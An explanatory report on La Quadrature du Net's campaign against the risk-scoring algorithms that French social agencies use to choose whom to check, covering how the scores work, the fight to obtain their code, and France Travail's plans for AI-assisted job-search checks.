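# La Quadrature du Net's "France contrôle" campaign on algorithms in French social administrations

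## What is "France contrôle", and how does it find out what the agencies do?

"France contrôle" is a campaign by La Quadrature du Net (LQDN), a French association that defends digital civil liberties, about the algorithms that French social administrations use to choose whose files to check. These agencies pay family benefits, pensions, unemployment insurance and medical costs, and their staff verify a share of the claims. Since 2010, some agencies have used a statistical model to help choose which files to check. The model gives each file a risk score, which estimates how likely the file is to contain an irregularity. This is usually an overpayment (*indu*), money paid through error or fraud to someone not entitled to it. LQDN prefers the term "suspicion score". It collects internal documents and computer code from the agencies, publishes them, and argues that the scores direct suspicion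 at the poor.

### Where the campaign came from

The campaign grew out of activism against benefit checks. La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) wrote in *Family Branch of the French Welfare System* (2022) that it had been working for about a year inside Stop Contrôles, a collective that helps people facing checks by the family benefit funds or the unemployment office. It had looked at the unemployment office first. On its page *CAF: Generalized rating of beneficiaries*, LQDN credits Stop Contrôles and Changer de Cap, a network for social and climate justice, with alerting it in 2022 to the scoring of family benefit recipients. *CAF : des exigences, d'autres orientations* (2022), signed jmfouquer, describes Changer de Cap's purpose as ending illegal and discriminatory practices at the funds and making known what recipients live through. The collectives had testimony from people who had gone through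 checks, while LQDN had experience in litigation and could read code.

The campaign's stated aims go beyond transparency. On its page, *Fight against algorithmic social control*, LQDN says it wants to map the algorithms and that data people hand over to receive benefits should never be used for social control. It calls the whole development a "liberal" version of a social credit system, which is a political judgment that source code can't settle. The page's narrower claims, about which agency scores whom and on what basis, can be checked.

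Five agencies come up throughout:

- The CNAF, the national family benefits fund, heads the local funds (CAF) and was by LQDN's account the first to score recipients.
- France Travail, the public employment service (Pôle emploi until January 2024), began experimenting with data mining against fraud in 2014.
- The CNAM, the national health insurance fund, tried out a score for low-income beneficiaries as early as 2010 and also has tools for spotting "atypical" doctors and nurses.
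- The CNAV, the national pension fund, has had a model for sorting pensioners' files since 2016.
- The MSA, the social security body for farmers and farm workers, is on LQDN's list of agencies that score.

The Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights) is the independent authority that handles complaints about public services and discrimination. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), it describes the use of algorithms across these bodies as patchy but strongly encouraged.

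### Asking for documents

Before it had any code, LQDN worked from published sources: a 2010 opinion by the CNIL (the data protection authority), a sociologist's book on benefit checks, and a 2013 article by a CNAF statistician. These let it list many of the criteria in the CAF score, but it could not tell how much each one counted or, for some, whether they raised or lowered the score.

Under French freedom of information law, anyone may ask an administration for a document it holds, including source code. If the administration refuses or does not reply within a month, the requester can ask the CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, for an opinion. The opinion is not binding, but the requester must seek it before asking an administrative court to order the release.

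La Quadrature du Net (2022) has put its detailed request to the CNAF online. LQDN asked for every input variable, with its cut-off points and statistical weight. It also asked for the variables that the statisticians tried and dropped, and for the same information on every earlier version since 2010. It requested minutes of the development team's meetings, as well as correspondence with the CNIL, other administrations and private firms. It gave the CNAF one month before it would go to the CADA.

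The CNAF refused, and LQDN describes what followed in its *Application instituting proceedings* (2024), which opened its court case against the scoring. In December 2022 the CADA found that the CNAF could release the earlier versions of the code in full. In March 2023 the CNAF sent two of them, dated 2010 and 2014, but withheld some variables from the 2014 version on the ground that they might "still be present in the model in force". It refused outright to release the model then in use, which it had built in 2018. The CADA's opinion was enough to obtain this partial release without a court order, although LQDN's campaign page describes a long legal battle for the code.

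The CNAF's reason for withholding the variables makes sense only if someone could use the list to escape a check. French law recognises that concern and lets an administration withhold a document whose release would hamper efforts to find or prevent offences. But the argument fits this model poorly. LQDN and the CNAF agree that the score is meant to find overpayments whatever the recipient's intention, and people who make an honest mistake on a form are not trying to evade anything. Many of the characteristics it uses, such as a child's age, are also hard to change without making a false declaration, which is itself an offence.

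The newspaper *Le Monde* used the same route, filing its own request in June 2023. *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, by its partner, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes what the CNAF sent. The 2010 and 2014 models had legible variable names. In the model then in use, most names had been replaced by labels such as "variable_1", but ten were still legible, perhaps by accident. Lighthouse Reports describes its copy of the 2014 code as full, while LQDN was still calling its own copy partial in October 2024.

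LQDN's document request produced an internal note by Vincent (2019), *Présentation des principales évolutions du métier de contrôleur des situations individuelles*, on how the work of CAF inspectors had changed over five years. The closest thing to a leak in the CAF file is a 2025 study by CNAF statisticians on which groups are over-represented among high scores. According to LQDN's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a later court filing, the CNAF gave the study to its ethics committee, which includes some of the organisations suing the CNAF, and did not mark it confidential. The claimants then produced the study in court, to the CNAF's displeasure. LQDN replies that anyone could have obtained it by asking.

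### What an individual can ask for

People who are scored have a separate set of rights. The Défenseur des droits (2025) traces the administration's duties to the 2016 Law for a Digital Republic, now part of the code on relations between the public and the administration. Under article L. 311-3-1 of that code, an administration that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm must say so in the decision itself. If the person asks, it must also explain the rules of the processing and the main features of how it applied them, including the data, the weights as they applied to that person, and how far the algorithm contributed to the outcome.

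The duty to inform depends on what counts as a "decision". The CNAF maintains that a member of staff decides on each check and that the score only helps. In the court case, it also argues that calculating a score is not a decision under European data protection law. If that view prevails, the duty to inform could no longer apply to the choice of whom to check, where the score matters most.

The right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not an agency has made a decision about someone. A score attached to a named person's file is personal data, so that person may ask the agency for it. La Quadrature du Net urges its readers to do so under the slogan "Ask for your score", and tells them that agencies must also explain the calculation. In 2022, however, it reported that the CAF was refusing further information even to people whose score had led to a check.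 A single score would also reveal little about the weights used to calculate it, so the campaign has depended on the code.

### How the CAF score works

LQDN published its analysis of the 2010 and 2014 models on 27 November 2023, according to *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a question to the government from the deputy Couturier. Lighthouse Reports and *Le Monde* published their analysis in December. Both analyses describe the mechanism as a logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest methods for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

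The CNAF builds its model from a set of past checks. Each year it draws a random sample of recipients, 10,500 files in the survey that La Quadrature du Net describes, and inspectors go through every one. Because the sample is random, the model does not simply reproduce earlier inspectors' hunches about whom to check. The statisticians then divide the files into those with a sizeable overpayment and the rest. For the 2018 model, sizeable meant at least €600 in total, over at least six months. Lighthouse Reports gives the threshold as €600 a month, which would be six times as high, but the CNAF's later documentation makes clear that the figure is a total.

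Next the statisticians look for characteristics that distinguish the two groups. For the 2018 model they tested 4,360 variables and kept 41. The 2014 model has 33, which together can take more than 100 values. According to Lighthouse Reports, more than half of these variables concern family circumstances, other personal characteristics and money. A high income lowers the score, while a low disposable income, a disability benefit, a recent divorce or a child over 18 raises it. The remaining variables record changes of address and dealings with the CAF, and their effects are sometimes odd. For example, the score is lower if a recipient last emailed the CAF less than two months ago, higher if the email was three or four months ago, and lower again at five months.

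Each value carries a coefficient, between −0.81 and +0.89 in the code that Lighthouse Reports examined. To score a file, the program adds up the coefficients that apply. The sum, *s*, can fall anywhere from −12.89 to 9.83, and a standard formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Suppose, using invented values, that a household starts from a baseline of −2, which gives a score of 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. Adding two characteristics worth +0.6 and +0.4 raises the sum to −1 and more than doubles the score, to about 0.27. The same two characteristics would move a household that starts at 0 from 0.50 to 0.73, and one that starts at +3 only from 0.95 to 0.98. A characteristic's effect on the score therefore depends on where the household starts, but its effect on the odds is constant. The odds are the chance of a sizeable overpayment divided by the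 chance of none. A coefficient of +0.6 always multiplies them by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Statisticians call this multiplier an odds ratio, and a characteristic raises the score if its ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1.

On the first of every month, the CNAF recalculates the scores of every household that receives a benefit, some 32 million people including children. Local funds then receive lists of files ranked from the highest score to the lowest. Lighthouse Reports took 0.6 as a rough threshold because 89% of the recipients the model flagged had scored at least 0.6. The household in the example, at 0.27, would probably not be contacted.

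How closely staff must follow the list is disputed. The CNAF says that inspectors also weigh other information and plan home visits around travel, and that a minimum interval separates two checks of the same file. According to the ethics committee's minutes from November 2025, which La Quadrature du Net quotes in court, almost all files with scores in the top 1% are checked, while files further down the list get far fewer checks.

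The model's share of checks depends heavily on what one counts. In a written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a deputy cited the CNAF's former director general, who in June 2022 had called data mining the leading source of files for checking. The CNAF's January 2026 press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF*, puts the share below 1% of the 31.5 million checks in 2024, but 92% of those were automatic corrections after data exchanges with other bodies. The relevant figure for anyone worried about intrusive checks is the 46% that the model supplied of the 91,000 on-site checks, where an inspector with special powers examines a household in depth.

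### What changed in January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the CNAF published the code of a new model on its website, the first time it had done so on its own initiative. The release consists of four programs. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), a technical note, lists every variable with its odds ratio and a justification. The fund had practical reasons to replace the old model, whose training data ended in March 2017, before reforms of the in-work benefit (*prime d'activité*) and housing aid. A bigger change came in March 2025, when the CAF began filling in recipients' quarterly income declarations using data from employers and other agencies. The CNAF reported that a year later, 96% of these declarations went through without a request for changes.

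A check can go back two years, so the new system combines a 17-variable model for the months before pre-filled declarations with an 11-variable model for the months since. The final score weights them by time, and the 17-variable model drops out in March 2027. The system still uses logistic regression to predict the same target, an overpayment of €600 over six months. It was trained on 12,000 randomly selected files from the 2022 and 2023 surveys, of which 18% contained such an overpayment. The CNAF will keep the models' weights fixed for several years, so the results of checks will not feed back into the scores.

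| Model | In use | Variables | What the CNAF has released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2010–2014 | a few dozen | Code, on request |
| 2014 | 2014 to 2019–2020 | 33 | Code, on request, with some variables missing from LQDN's copy |
| 2018 | late 2019 to end of 2025 | 41 | Code with most variable names hidden, to *Le Monde* |
| 2025 (name in use: DMDE 2026) | since January 2026 | 17 and 11 | Code, weights and explanatory note, online |

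The CNAF left out nationality, sex and address. It also dropped what it calls behavioural data, such as logins and contacts with the fund, so nothing replaces the strange email rule. Earlier checks and disputes no longer count either. Disability benefits remained candidates until the statistical selection eliminated them.

The 11-variable model still relies heavily on economic circumstances. An in-work benefit of more than €250 a month multiplies the odds of a sizeable overpayment by 2.6. Total benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month multiply them by 1.8, and a partner without a job by 1.3. A household with all three has about six times the odds of an otherwise identical household at the reference level on each. An income of at least twice the minimum wage multiplies the odds by 0.4. The CNAF's explanation is largely that people on larger, income-tested benefits have more to declare and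 that each mistake costs more.

A new variable applies to recipients who have corrected the pre-filled income downwards at least twice, by more than €150 a month on average, without the specialist unit reviewing the correction. It multiplies their odds by 2.9, as much as any other characteristic in the model. The CNAF concedes in a footnote that this is an exception to its rule against behavioural data. The training files end in March 2023, before pre-filled declarations existed, so the statisticians apparently used a stand-in, the gap between what people had declared and what the income data would have shown. Hiding earnings would produce such a gap, but so would an employer reporting the wrong amount, and a recipient who corrects that mistake now gets a higher score.

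The note also contradicts itself. In the passage on bias, the CNAF says it excluded from the outset all variables that match grounds of discrimination in French law, except economic situation. Some pages earlier, it says it did not exclude disability benefits at the outset and kept certain age criteria where benefit rules justified them. The earlier account is accurate, as both models include the presence of a child over 19.

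In *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), LQDN welcomed the move towards transparency but continued its case. It told the court that, five days after publishing its new code, the CNAF had filed a brief defending the secrecy of its current code. The release weakens the old argument for secrecy, since the fund now uses a model whose weights are all public. But the CNAF did not publish the code of the 2018 model, which had led to more than 700,000 investigations by late 2023. LQDN requested that code on 28 January 2026 and had received no reply when it filed its observations in February.

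## How does France Travail choose and check jobseekers?

CAF uses its score to find overpayments. France Travail also has to check whether registered jobseekers are looking for work, and most of LQDN's dispute with the agency concerns this job-search check (*contrôle de la recherche d'emploi*, CRE). An inspector first reviews the jobseeker's existing file. If it does not show enough of a search, the jobseeker gets a questionnaire and usually a telephone interview. Inspectors value the interview because it brings out health problems, family circumstances and travel constraints, and because some people struggle with forms.

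A jobseeker can fail this check without committing fraud, for example by applying for too few jobs, even if they declared every hour of work correctly. The agency, then called Pôle emploi, first used algorithms for a different purpose, to find fraud.

### Data mining against fraud, from 2014

Pôle emploi took the idea of data mining from the CAF. According to La Quadrature du Net (LQDN), the first trials did not seem to convince its managers, and new ones followed in the early 2020s. Pôle emploi then assured LQDN that it used no algorithm for job-search checks and that its algorithms looked for "scams" such as identity theft and forged documents. LQDN published this assurance and said it was waiting for further documentation. Nothing in the later disclosures shows that the assurance was false when Pôle emploi gave it, but it covered only the tools in use at the time.

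Fraud alerts have since come to carry more serious consequences. Hurlin (2026), in *Fraude au chômage*, reports that a law of 25 June 2026 lets France Travail suspend unemployment benefit for up to three months on serious suspicion of fraud. Opponents argued in an Assemblée nationale amendment that people who had only made a mistake on a declaration could lose their income before anyone had proved intent.

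### The 2024 dispute and the reformed check

Besides fraud, an employment service may want to predict which jobseekers risk long-term unemployment. *The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool* (Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi, 2024) uses interviews and written sources to trace how algorithms meant to do this gained acceptance inside the French service before they reached front-line advisers. An agency can use such predictions to offer more help, but it can also use much the same data to decide whom to check.

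LQDN published an article on the rise of "algorithmic control" at France Travail on 25 June 2024, and the agency's director general exercised his right of reply. *IA et algorithme de profilage* (2024), a leaflet from the union Solidaires, quotes his reply, in which he described algorithms and AI as decision aids for advisers, or as a way to reduce their paperwork so they could spend more time supporting jobseekers. The union pointed out that he did not deny profiling people to measure their risk of fraud. The lack of a denial is weak evidence of what the agency was doing, but calling the tools decision aids doesn't answer the criticism either, because a list of people to check is also a decision aid.

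The leaflet also lists four tools on trial in two regions, Centre-Val de Loire and Pays de la Loire, from May 2024:

- Chat FT answers advisers' questions about the rules and drafts replies to jobseekers' emails.
- Neo reads an adviser's interview conclusions and suggests what to enter in the information system.
- Gojob picks the best candidate for a vacancy and contacts that person directly.
- Match FT connects employers and jobseekers without a job advertisement or a CV.

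None of the four selects people for checks. Neo could still affect a later check, since the file an inspector reads includes interview reports.

France Travail was meanwhile testing a new version of the job-search check itself. Its slides for a working group on 18 June 2024, *Evolutions du contrôle de la recherche d’emploi* (2024), describe the pilot as preparation for changes in 2025. The slides became public through Ma Dada, a website for freedom of information requests, after someone asked about the algorithm used in the pilot.

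The reformed check is now in use. According to Vie publique, the government's public information website, specialised advisers use a "bundle of indications" (*faisceau d'indices*) to judge whether a jobseeker has met their obligations. The indications include alerts from the advisers who support jobseekers in local agencies, so an adviser who helps someone look for work can also contribute to the case against them. A decree of 30 May 2025 added graduated sanctions, from partial suspension of benefit to removal from the register.

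LQDN returned to the subject in May 2025, accusing France Travail of using "robots" to check people. Ground News' *France Travail Is Suspected of Using “Robots” to “Control” the Unemployed* carries a summary by the technology site 01net, saying the agency allegedly used algorithms to monitor people on unemployment benefit or the RSA, the minimum income for people with little or no other income. The word "robots" doesn't make clear how much the software did. It might have only gathered traces of a job search for an inspector, or it might have had more influence by sorting people into likely offenders and the rest. The reform is official policy, but the role of the robots in it rests on LQDN's account.

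### An algorithm to pick the files

On 20 July 2026, LQDN, working with Radio France's investigation unit, disclosed stronger evidence that France Travail wanted an algorithm to select people for job-search checks. The evidence was an internal document on a project called "Targeting the job-search check". *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports that the document is dated 10 December 2025 and that France Travail had presented it to its advisory committee on AI ethics.

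France Travail's stated aim is to use AI to "identify files requiring in-depth examination" and feed them automatically into the tool that inspectors use. Olcina (2026), in *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour choisir les demandeurs d’emploi à contrôler*, quotes those words from the document and reports that the model uses "26 key variables". Press accounts name about ten of them:

- declared activities, including self-employment
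- recent interviews with the agency
- visibility to recruiters, including whether the person has put a CV online
- level of education
- time since registration
- which of the agency's services the person uses, and how intensively
- whether the person is looking for work in an occupation with a labour shortage
- cancelled or postponed appointments
- past breaches, such as a missed appointment

The list combines details from Olcina, 24matins' *France Travail et l'IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026) and Bernard's *France Travail veut utiliser une IA pour surveiller les chômeurs* (2026). None of them gives the variables' weights or reports whether a variable makes a check more or less likely. A higher level of education, for instance, could make one more likely or less likely. LQDN could use the source code to answer such questions about the CAF models, but Jonniaux reports that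 France Travail refuses to release the code of its AI systems.

Several of the known variables record how a person deals with France Travail. Someone who finds vacancies through former colleagues and has never put a CV on the agency's website may be searching hard but leave little trace in their file. An inspector can discover this in an interview, but the model uses only the file, so they could be more likely to be checked. Nobody outside the agency can confirm this without the model's weights.

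The developers trained the model on about 60,000 past checks that staff had labelled "suspect" or "non suspect". The model sorts new files into the same two classes, and inspectors check the "suspect" files first. "Suspect" is an odd label for a completed check, which should have established whether the person met the obligations. The label also depends more on judgment than the CAF's, because France Travail inspectors have to decide how much job searching is enough, while the CAF model is trained to predict overpayments above a fixed sum.

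How France Travail chose those 60,000 people for checks also affects what the model learned. The CNAF trains its score on randomly drawn files, whereas France Travail selects people for checks in several ways. According to a later LQDN article, some checks are random, some target particular groups such as cross-border workers or people in insecure jobs, and some follow an algorithm's selection. France Travail already focused on shortage occupations before the new model. Its *Bilan du contrôle de la recherche d’emploi en 2023* (2024) states that more than half of that year's checks concerned people who were looking for work in such occupations, had taken a training course, or both. If the training data has the same make-up, the model has learned mainly from groups that the agency had already chosen to examine.

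Details in several 2026 reports indicate that France Travail was testing the model on people who had left their jobs through a *rupture conventionnelle*, a termination agreed between employer and employee that gives access to unemployment benefit. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* (2026) puts the test at 7,000 files, but this figure doesn't measure how often the "suspect" label was right. Leclerc (2026), in *France Travail utilise désormais un algorithme pour noter chaque demandeur d'emploi*, makes the broader claim that the agency already scores every jobseeker, which the details in the other reports don't support.

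In the document, France Travail proposes to "extend the use of the model to other groups" and to send inspectors targeted lists every month. Martin (2026), in *France Travail*, describes the lists as daily, but they are monthly in the document, which Olcina quotes directly. LQDN calculates that the model could eventually assess more than 6 million people a month, now that RSA recipients also have to register. That figure covers the whole register, including people in categories D and E, who cannot fail a job-search check because they do not have to look for work, for example because they are ill, in training or in a subsidised job.

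The algorithm does not impose sanctions. France Travail defends it as a way to remove preconceptions, since it proposes files "on the basis of objective criteria". A model applies the same rule to every file, which different inspectors may not do. But if inspectors' preconceptions influenced the labels in the training data, a model can apply those preconceptions consistently too.

In January 2026, between the committee meeting and the disclosure, France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes, warned that France Travail's use of AI carried high risks involving personal data, transparency and bias, 24matins reports. The auditors found that the agency had been using AI for almost ten years to improve its service and efficiency. It spent €18.7 million on AI between 2023 and 2025, compared with €26.2 million for the ministries.

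### A language model to read them

The next project would change what happens after someone has been selected. It would give the staff who carry out job-search checks a generative AI tool of the same type as ChatGPT. France Travail presented the project to the same ethics committee on 30 June 2026, and La Quadrature du Net published the presentation on 23 October, the day the news site Mediapart reported on it. La Quadrature du Net's *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026) calls this an experiment, but most of what it describes is still a plan.

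In the first stage, the AI would read the file of a person already selected for a check, including their administrative, professional and personal situation, interview reports and the assessment of their job prospects. It would then produce a "structured" report with a "summary and points of attention", to prepare the conclusions of the check. It could not start a check or contact anyone. The data would come from a store called the "Datamart". LQDN does not know exactly what the store contains, but expects it to include at least the person's file, the assessment and all exchanges with inspectors. Bernard adds that the document mentions monitoring the 15 hours of weekly activity required under the full employment law, which applies to RSA recipients and others.

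France Travail's aims go beyond summaries. LQDN quotes the document's aims to "set up continuous checking", allow the "detection of weak signals", and achieve the "systematisation of checks", which the agency hopes to reach by 2030. By LQDN's account, the document links this last aim to automating the whole process, from choosing people to carrying out the check.

LQDN then describes how such a system might work. France Travail would give the AI access to the data of everyone on the register. With a simple change to its instructions, the AI could choose whom to check and email or text them its own questions. In doubtful cases it could demand documents, and at the end it would close the case or pass it to staff for a possible sanction. This part is LQDN's projection, although Bernard attributes much of it to the document. LQDN concedes in a footnote that, besides new instructions, the AI might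 need tools for sending emails or changing a database.

The projection is plausible. "Continuous checking" is an odd description of a tool that only summarises the files of people someone else has picked, and looking for weak signals makes more sense across many files than in one an inspector has already opened. These phrases suggest that France Travail wants AI to do more than prepare paperwork, but they do not show that it has decided to let an AI question jobseekers, or to let it close cases without an inspector. LQDN has called for the project, which it sees as a national pilot, to be withdrawn immediately.

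France Travail told Mediapart, in a reply that Bernard quotes, that the tools would improve its support for jobseekers and that any sanction would still rest on an adviser's examination of the person's individual situation. This addresses the fear of automatic sanctions, at least for the first stage, but does not settle who or what will choose the people to examine. Bernard also raises the problem of automation bias, the tendency of staff to follow a system's recommendation without questioning it enough. An inspector who starts from a list of "points of attention" would have to spend time going back to the file to notice what the AI had left out.

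### The number of checks

The volume of checks has grown almost fivefold since 2017, and most of the increase came after 2023.

| Year | Job-search checks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 200,000 | Olcina |
| 2023 | 523,400 | France Travail |
| 2025 | 944,000 | Olcina |
| 2026 | about 1.1 million | Implied by La Quadrature du Net, from internal documents |
| 2027 | 1.5 million (target) | La Quadrature du Net |

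Gabriel Attal announced a target of 1.5 million checks for 2027, 400,000 (36%) more than in 2026. According to the generative AI document, France Travail expects the time saved by the new tool to help it reach this target "with constant staff". If the same staff work the same hours, the average time available for each check falls by about 27%. The AI would have to save at least that much time for inspectors to examine each case as closely as before. The amendment in the Assemblée nationale refers to 515 planned job cuts at the agency, which would reduce the time per check further if they affected the checking teams.

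According to France Travail's results for 2023, 83% of checks either confirmed that the person was looking for work or led to what the agency calls *redynamisation*, a renewed effort to find a job. People who were "redynamised" had presumably not been doing enough before the check, so the share who were already searching properly must be lower than 83%. The remaining 17% amounts to about 89,000 checks.

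These proportions help to illustrate how often a "suspect" label might be right. Suppose that 17% of the 7,000 people in the test, or 1,190, were failing to meet their obligations, and that the model labels 70% of them "suspect", along with 20% of everyone else (both rates are invented). It would then flag 833 people correctly and 1,162 wrongly. An inspector working through that list would find a breach in 42% of cases instead of 17%, which explains why such a tool appeals to an agency with a target to meet, even though most of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

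## What has the campaign found at the health, pension and farm funds, and in their work with the police?

LQDN has obtained code or internal documents from the CAF and France Travail. Its campaign page gives far less detail about the other three agencies, but the Défenseur des droits published an inventory in April 2026 that covers all five. The authority's staff questioned every national body and visited six local or regional offices, including one health insurance fund and one pension fund. They did not visit an MSA office or hold a hearing with the MSA's national fund, so the inventory's account of the MSA's tool relies on what the national fund told them.

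### Health insurance

The CNAM scores people who receive *complémentaire santé solidaire* (C2S), free or low-cost cover available only to people on low incomes. It pays the part of a medical bill that basic health insurance does not. C2S began in 2019, so the 2010 trial that La Quadrature du Net reports must have concerned an earlier scheme.

The current score is past the trial stage. According to the Défenseur des droits, the CNAM's tool calculates it from a fixed set of variables, and local funds regularly run a query to list the files. Staff select for checking the files with the highest scores, some chosen at random, and some that another person or body has reported. The checks all happen after the fund has granted the cover.

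The CNAM told the Défenseur that it wants to avoid in-depth, potentially intrusive checks that might achieve nothing. It said its funds check nobody who scores below a certain minimum, and that a high score does not always lead to a check because staff numbers limit how many they can do. But it could not say what the minimum was, so nobody outside the CNAM can tell whether the rule exempts most C2S recipients or hardly any.

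Random checks show a fund how many irregularities its score misses, which it could not learn by examining only high-scoring files. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors find a problem in 30% of the files the score selects and in 10% of those they draw at random. The score then finds problems three times as often as random selection. If the random checks later turn up many problems among people with low scores, the CNAM knows that it needs different variables, and it says it would change them. This only works if the random draw includes people below the minimum score, which seems to conflict with the CNAM's statement that it checks none of them.

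LQDN describes the CNAM as having "an arsenal of risk-scoring algorithms" for patients and health professionals. For patients, the inventory lists one score, which covers only C2S, and queries that CNAM specialists wrote to search reimbursement data for fake sick notes. LQDN is right that the CNAM holds an enormous amount of sensitive data on more than 69 million people, but this does not show which data the C2S score uses. LQDN says that CNAM managers have resisted even minimal transparency and that it has started legal action to learn more.

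A score for C2S recipients can help find people who have the cover and shouldn't, but it can't find people who are entitled to it and don't have it. CNLE (2025), an opinion by France's national council on poverty and social exclusion, reports that only 56% of the people entitled to C2S had it in 2021, the latest year with an estimate. Take-up was 69% for the free version and 34% for the version with a contribution.

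### Doctors and nurses

According to La Quadrature du Net, the CNAM also set out in 2014 to develop tools for finding "atypical profiles" among health professionals. The group says that doctors and nurses are now "suspects". An atypical profile is weaker evidence than the word "suspects" implies. A nurse who bills for far more home visits than colleagues may be inventing them, or may be the only nurse for several villages. Someone has to check the bills to find out, because the tool can only detect the unusual pattern.

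The financial case for examining professionals is nonetheless stronger than the case for scoring C2S recipients. The Défenseur des droits cites the HCFiPS, a public council on the funding of social protection, which estimates social fraud at €13 billion in 2024, including €1.71 billion in health insurance. The council attributes about 12% of all social fraud, or roughly €1.6 billion, to health professionals, so they probably account for most of the health insurance total.

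In 2024 the CNAM also set up six interregional teams for large investigations. Their members have some of the powers of criminal investigators, and they work on organised fraud, new fraud methods, and schemes that use social media or the dark web.

### Pensions

The algorithm that LQDN says has been "sorting out good and bad pensioners" since 2016 is presumably the tool that the Défenseur des droits calls OCDC. Fraud specialists write queries for particular combinations of data and decide by hand how many points each query is worth, whereas the CAF's model is trained on past checks. A file that matches several queries gets a higher rating and moves up the list. Each year, staff revise the points to reflect the risk of fraud and the money at stake.

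Because people write all of OCDC's rules, the CNAV could explain exactly why a given pensioner was on the list. But the rules depend on what the specialists already believe about fraud. The CAF's random sample can show that a plausible suspicion is wrong. The inventory mentions no such test for OCDC, although the CNAV wants to measure how well it works.

To do so, it has made the tool more binding. Since 2025, local pension funds have had to check every file the CNAV sends them, and the number of files depends on how many they can handle. Their inspectors can see the risk score, whereas CAF inspectors are not supposed to know it. The CNAV says its inspectors examine the whole file whatever the score, but one who knows the score is high may look harder for a problem.

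The HCFiPS estimated pension fraud at €40 million in 2024, only about 0.3% of all social fraud, in a system that pays nearly 15 million people. The CNAV nevertheless plans, in its agreement with the state, to use more data mining and AI to select files. It told the Défenseur that it was not working on any new model.

### Proof of life by facial recognition

The CNAV is also involved in a biometric check for pensioners who live abroad. All of them have to prove that they are alive, so the check is not a risk score. The funds learn of the deaths of pensioners in France from the civil register. Pensioners abroad have traditionally had to send in a certificate stamped by a consulate or a local authority, and the funds could suspend the pension if it did not arrive within a month.

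La Quadrature du Net says that the state authorised facial recognition for this purpose in July 2023, after a campaign that stigmatised pensioners in the Maghreb as people who keep drawing a pension after death. Some pensioners have been able to use it since 2024. It is optional for now, but the Défenseur des droits reports that it is meant to become the main method, with other methods as exceptions. The authority also notes that 89% of the CNAV's pensioners abroad were born outside France, so a change in procedure mainly affects people who came to France to work and later left.

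The data protection authority, the CNIL, questioned whether the system needed to collect so much data from identity documents. It proposed a design that would use less data, be at least as secure, and accept documents from any country. The Défenseur mainly worries that pensioners who are frail, isolated or unable to use the technology will lose their income.

Paper certificates can have the same result. The Défenseur describes a pensioner in Portugal, Monsieur D, whose payments stopped even though he had sent a certificate. He sent five more and got his pension back eight months later, after the Défenseur intervened. He had the same problem with the next year's certificate. The main reasons were that the stamp was missing, in the wrong place or made illegible by scanning, and nobody had told him. Facial recognition might have spared him these problems. The Défenseur therefore recommends keeping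 several methods, telling pensioners about them, and restoring payments quickly once someone has proved they are alive.

### The farm fund and the rest of the inventory

LQDN's campaign page names the MSA but doesn't describe how its tool works. According to the Défenseur des droits, the MSA averages two risk scores calculated by different methods. A file with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore gets 0.6 and ranks below a file with two scores of 0.7. Like the CAF's tool, the MSA's covers family benefits, but it also covers the payment of social contributions on wages. For family benefits, the MSA counts any overpayment above €200 as an irregularity, while the CAF's model is designed to detect overpayments of at least €600 over six months. The MSA calls its tool a decision aid and says that a high score does not always lead to a check.

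All the agencies describe their tools in similar terms, but they differ in how much choice they leave to local staff.

| Agency | How the tool picks files | What local staff must do |
|---|---|---|
| CNAF | Statistical model trained on random checks | Check every listed file on documents; managers choose among listed files for home visits |
| CNAM (C2S only) | Risk score from set variables | Check high scores as staffing allows, plus some random files |
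| MSA | Average of two risk scores | Check certain files; choose among the others |
| CNAV | Points from queries that specialists write | Check every file, since 2025 |
| France Travail (fraud) | One tool for fictitious jobs, one for undeclared work | Nothing: it dropped the first in 2023 and is phasing out the second |

France Travail gave up the fictitious-jobs algorithm, which looked for forged documents, because it was rarely right. The other tool is losing its purpose, since employers' monthly declarations now reveal most undeclared work. On this basis, the inventory reports that France Travail no longer uses any algorithm against fraud and error. The agency had already shown its ethics committee the model for selecting job-search checks, but that model looks for neither fraud nor error. Anyone who read only the inventory would therefore miss the tool that now worries LQDN most.

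The CAF has another source of targets besides its score. In 2021 the CNAF created a national service against "high-stakes" fraud, which matches large datasets and sends local funds lists of people to check on about fifteen themes, such as false bank details. These checks are compulsory. In some funds they make up more than half of all checks, and according to the CNAF they accounted for 30% of the fraud cases that CAF inspectors detected in 2025. One fund told the Défenseur that the main query it received was whether people really live in France. Falsely claiming to live there is not obviously a sophisticated kind of fraud. The lists also leave local funds less time to follow up reports from outside, including those from the police.

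### Checks that start with the police

The CAF leaflet *La politique de contrôle* lists data mining and reports from staff and outside partners among the ways the funds choose whom to check. Police officers and gendarmes can make such reports through the CODAF, the anti-fraud committees in each department that bring them together with the CAF, the health insurance funds and France Travail.

LQDN published an article on these reports in September 2025 and returned to them when it went to court over the system in November 2026. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says that the CAF carries out several thousand checks a year at the request of the police, who do not have to give a reason beyond suspecting that someone is receiving benefits illegally. It does not specify how many of these checks are home visits. If all of them were, every thousand would equal about 1% of the 91,000 on-site checks the CAF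 carried out in 2024.

CAF inspectors also get information from police files. An officer who reports someone can attach documents, such as a record of a police interview. A former CAF inspector told LQDN that inspectors often start the exchange themselves by calling police contacts they have made through the CODAF and asking what the files contain about a person they are checking. A formal transmission follows. Inspectors are especially interested in the "social" part of police records, which covers a person's family, work and private life.

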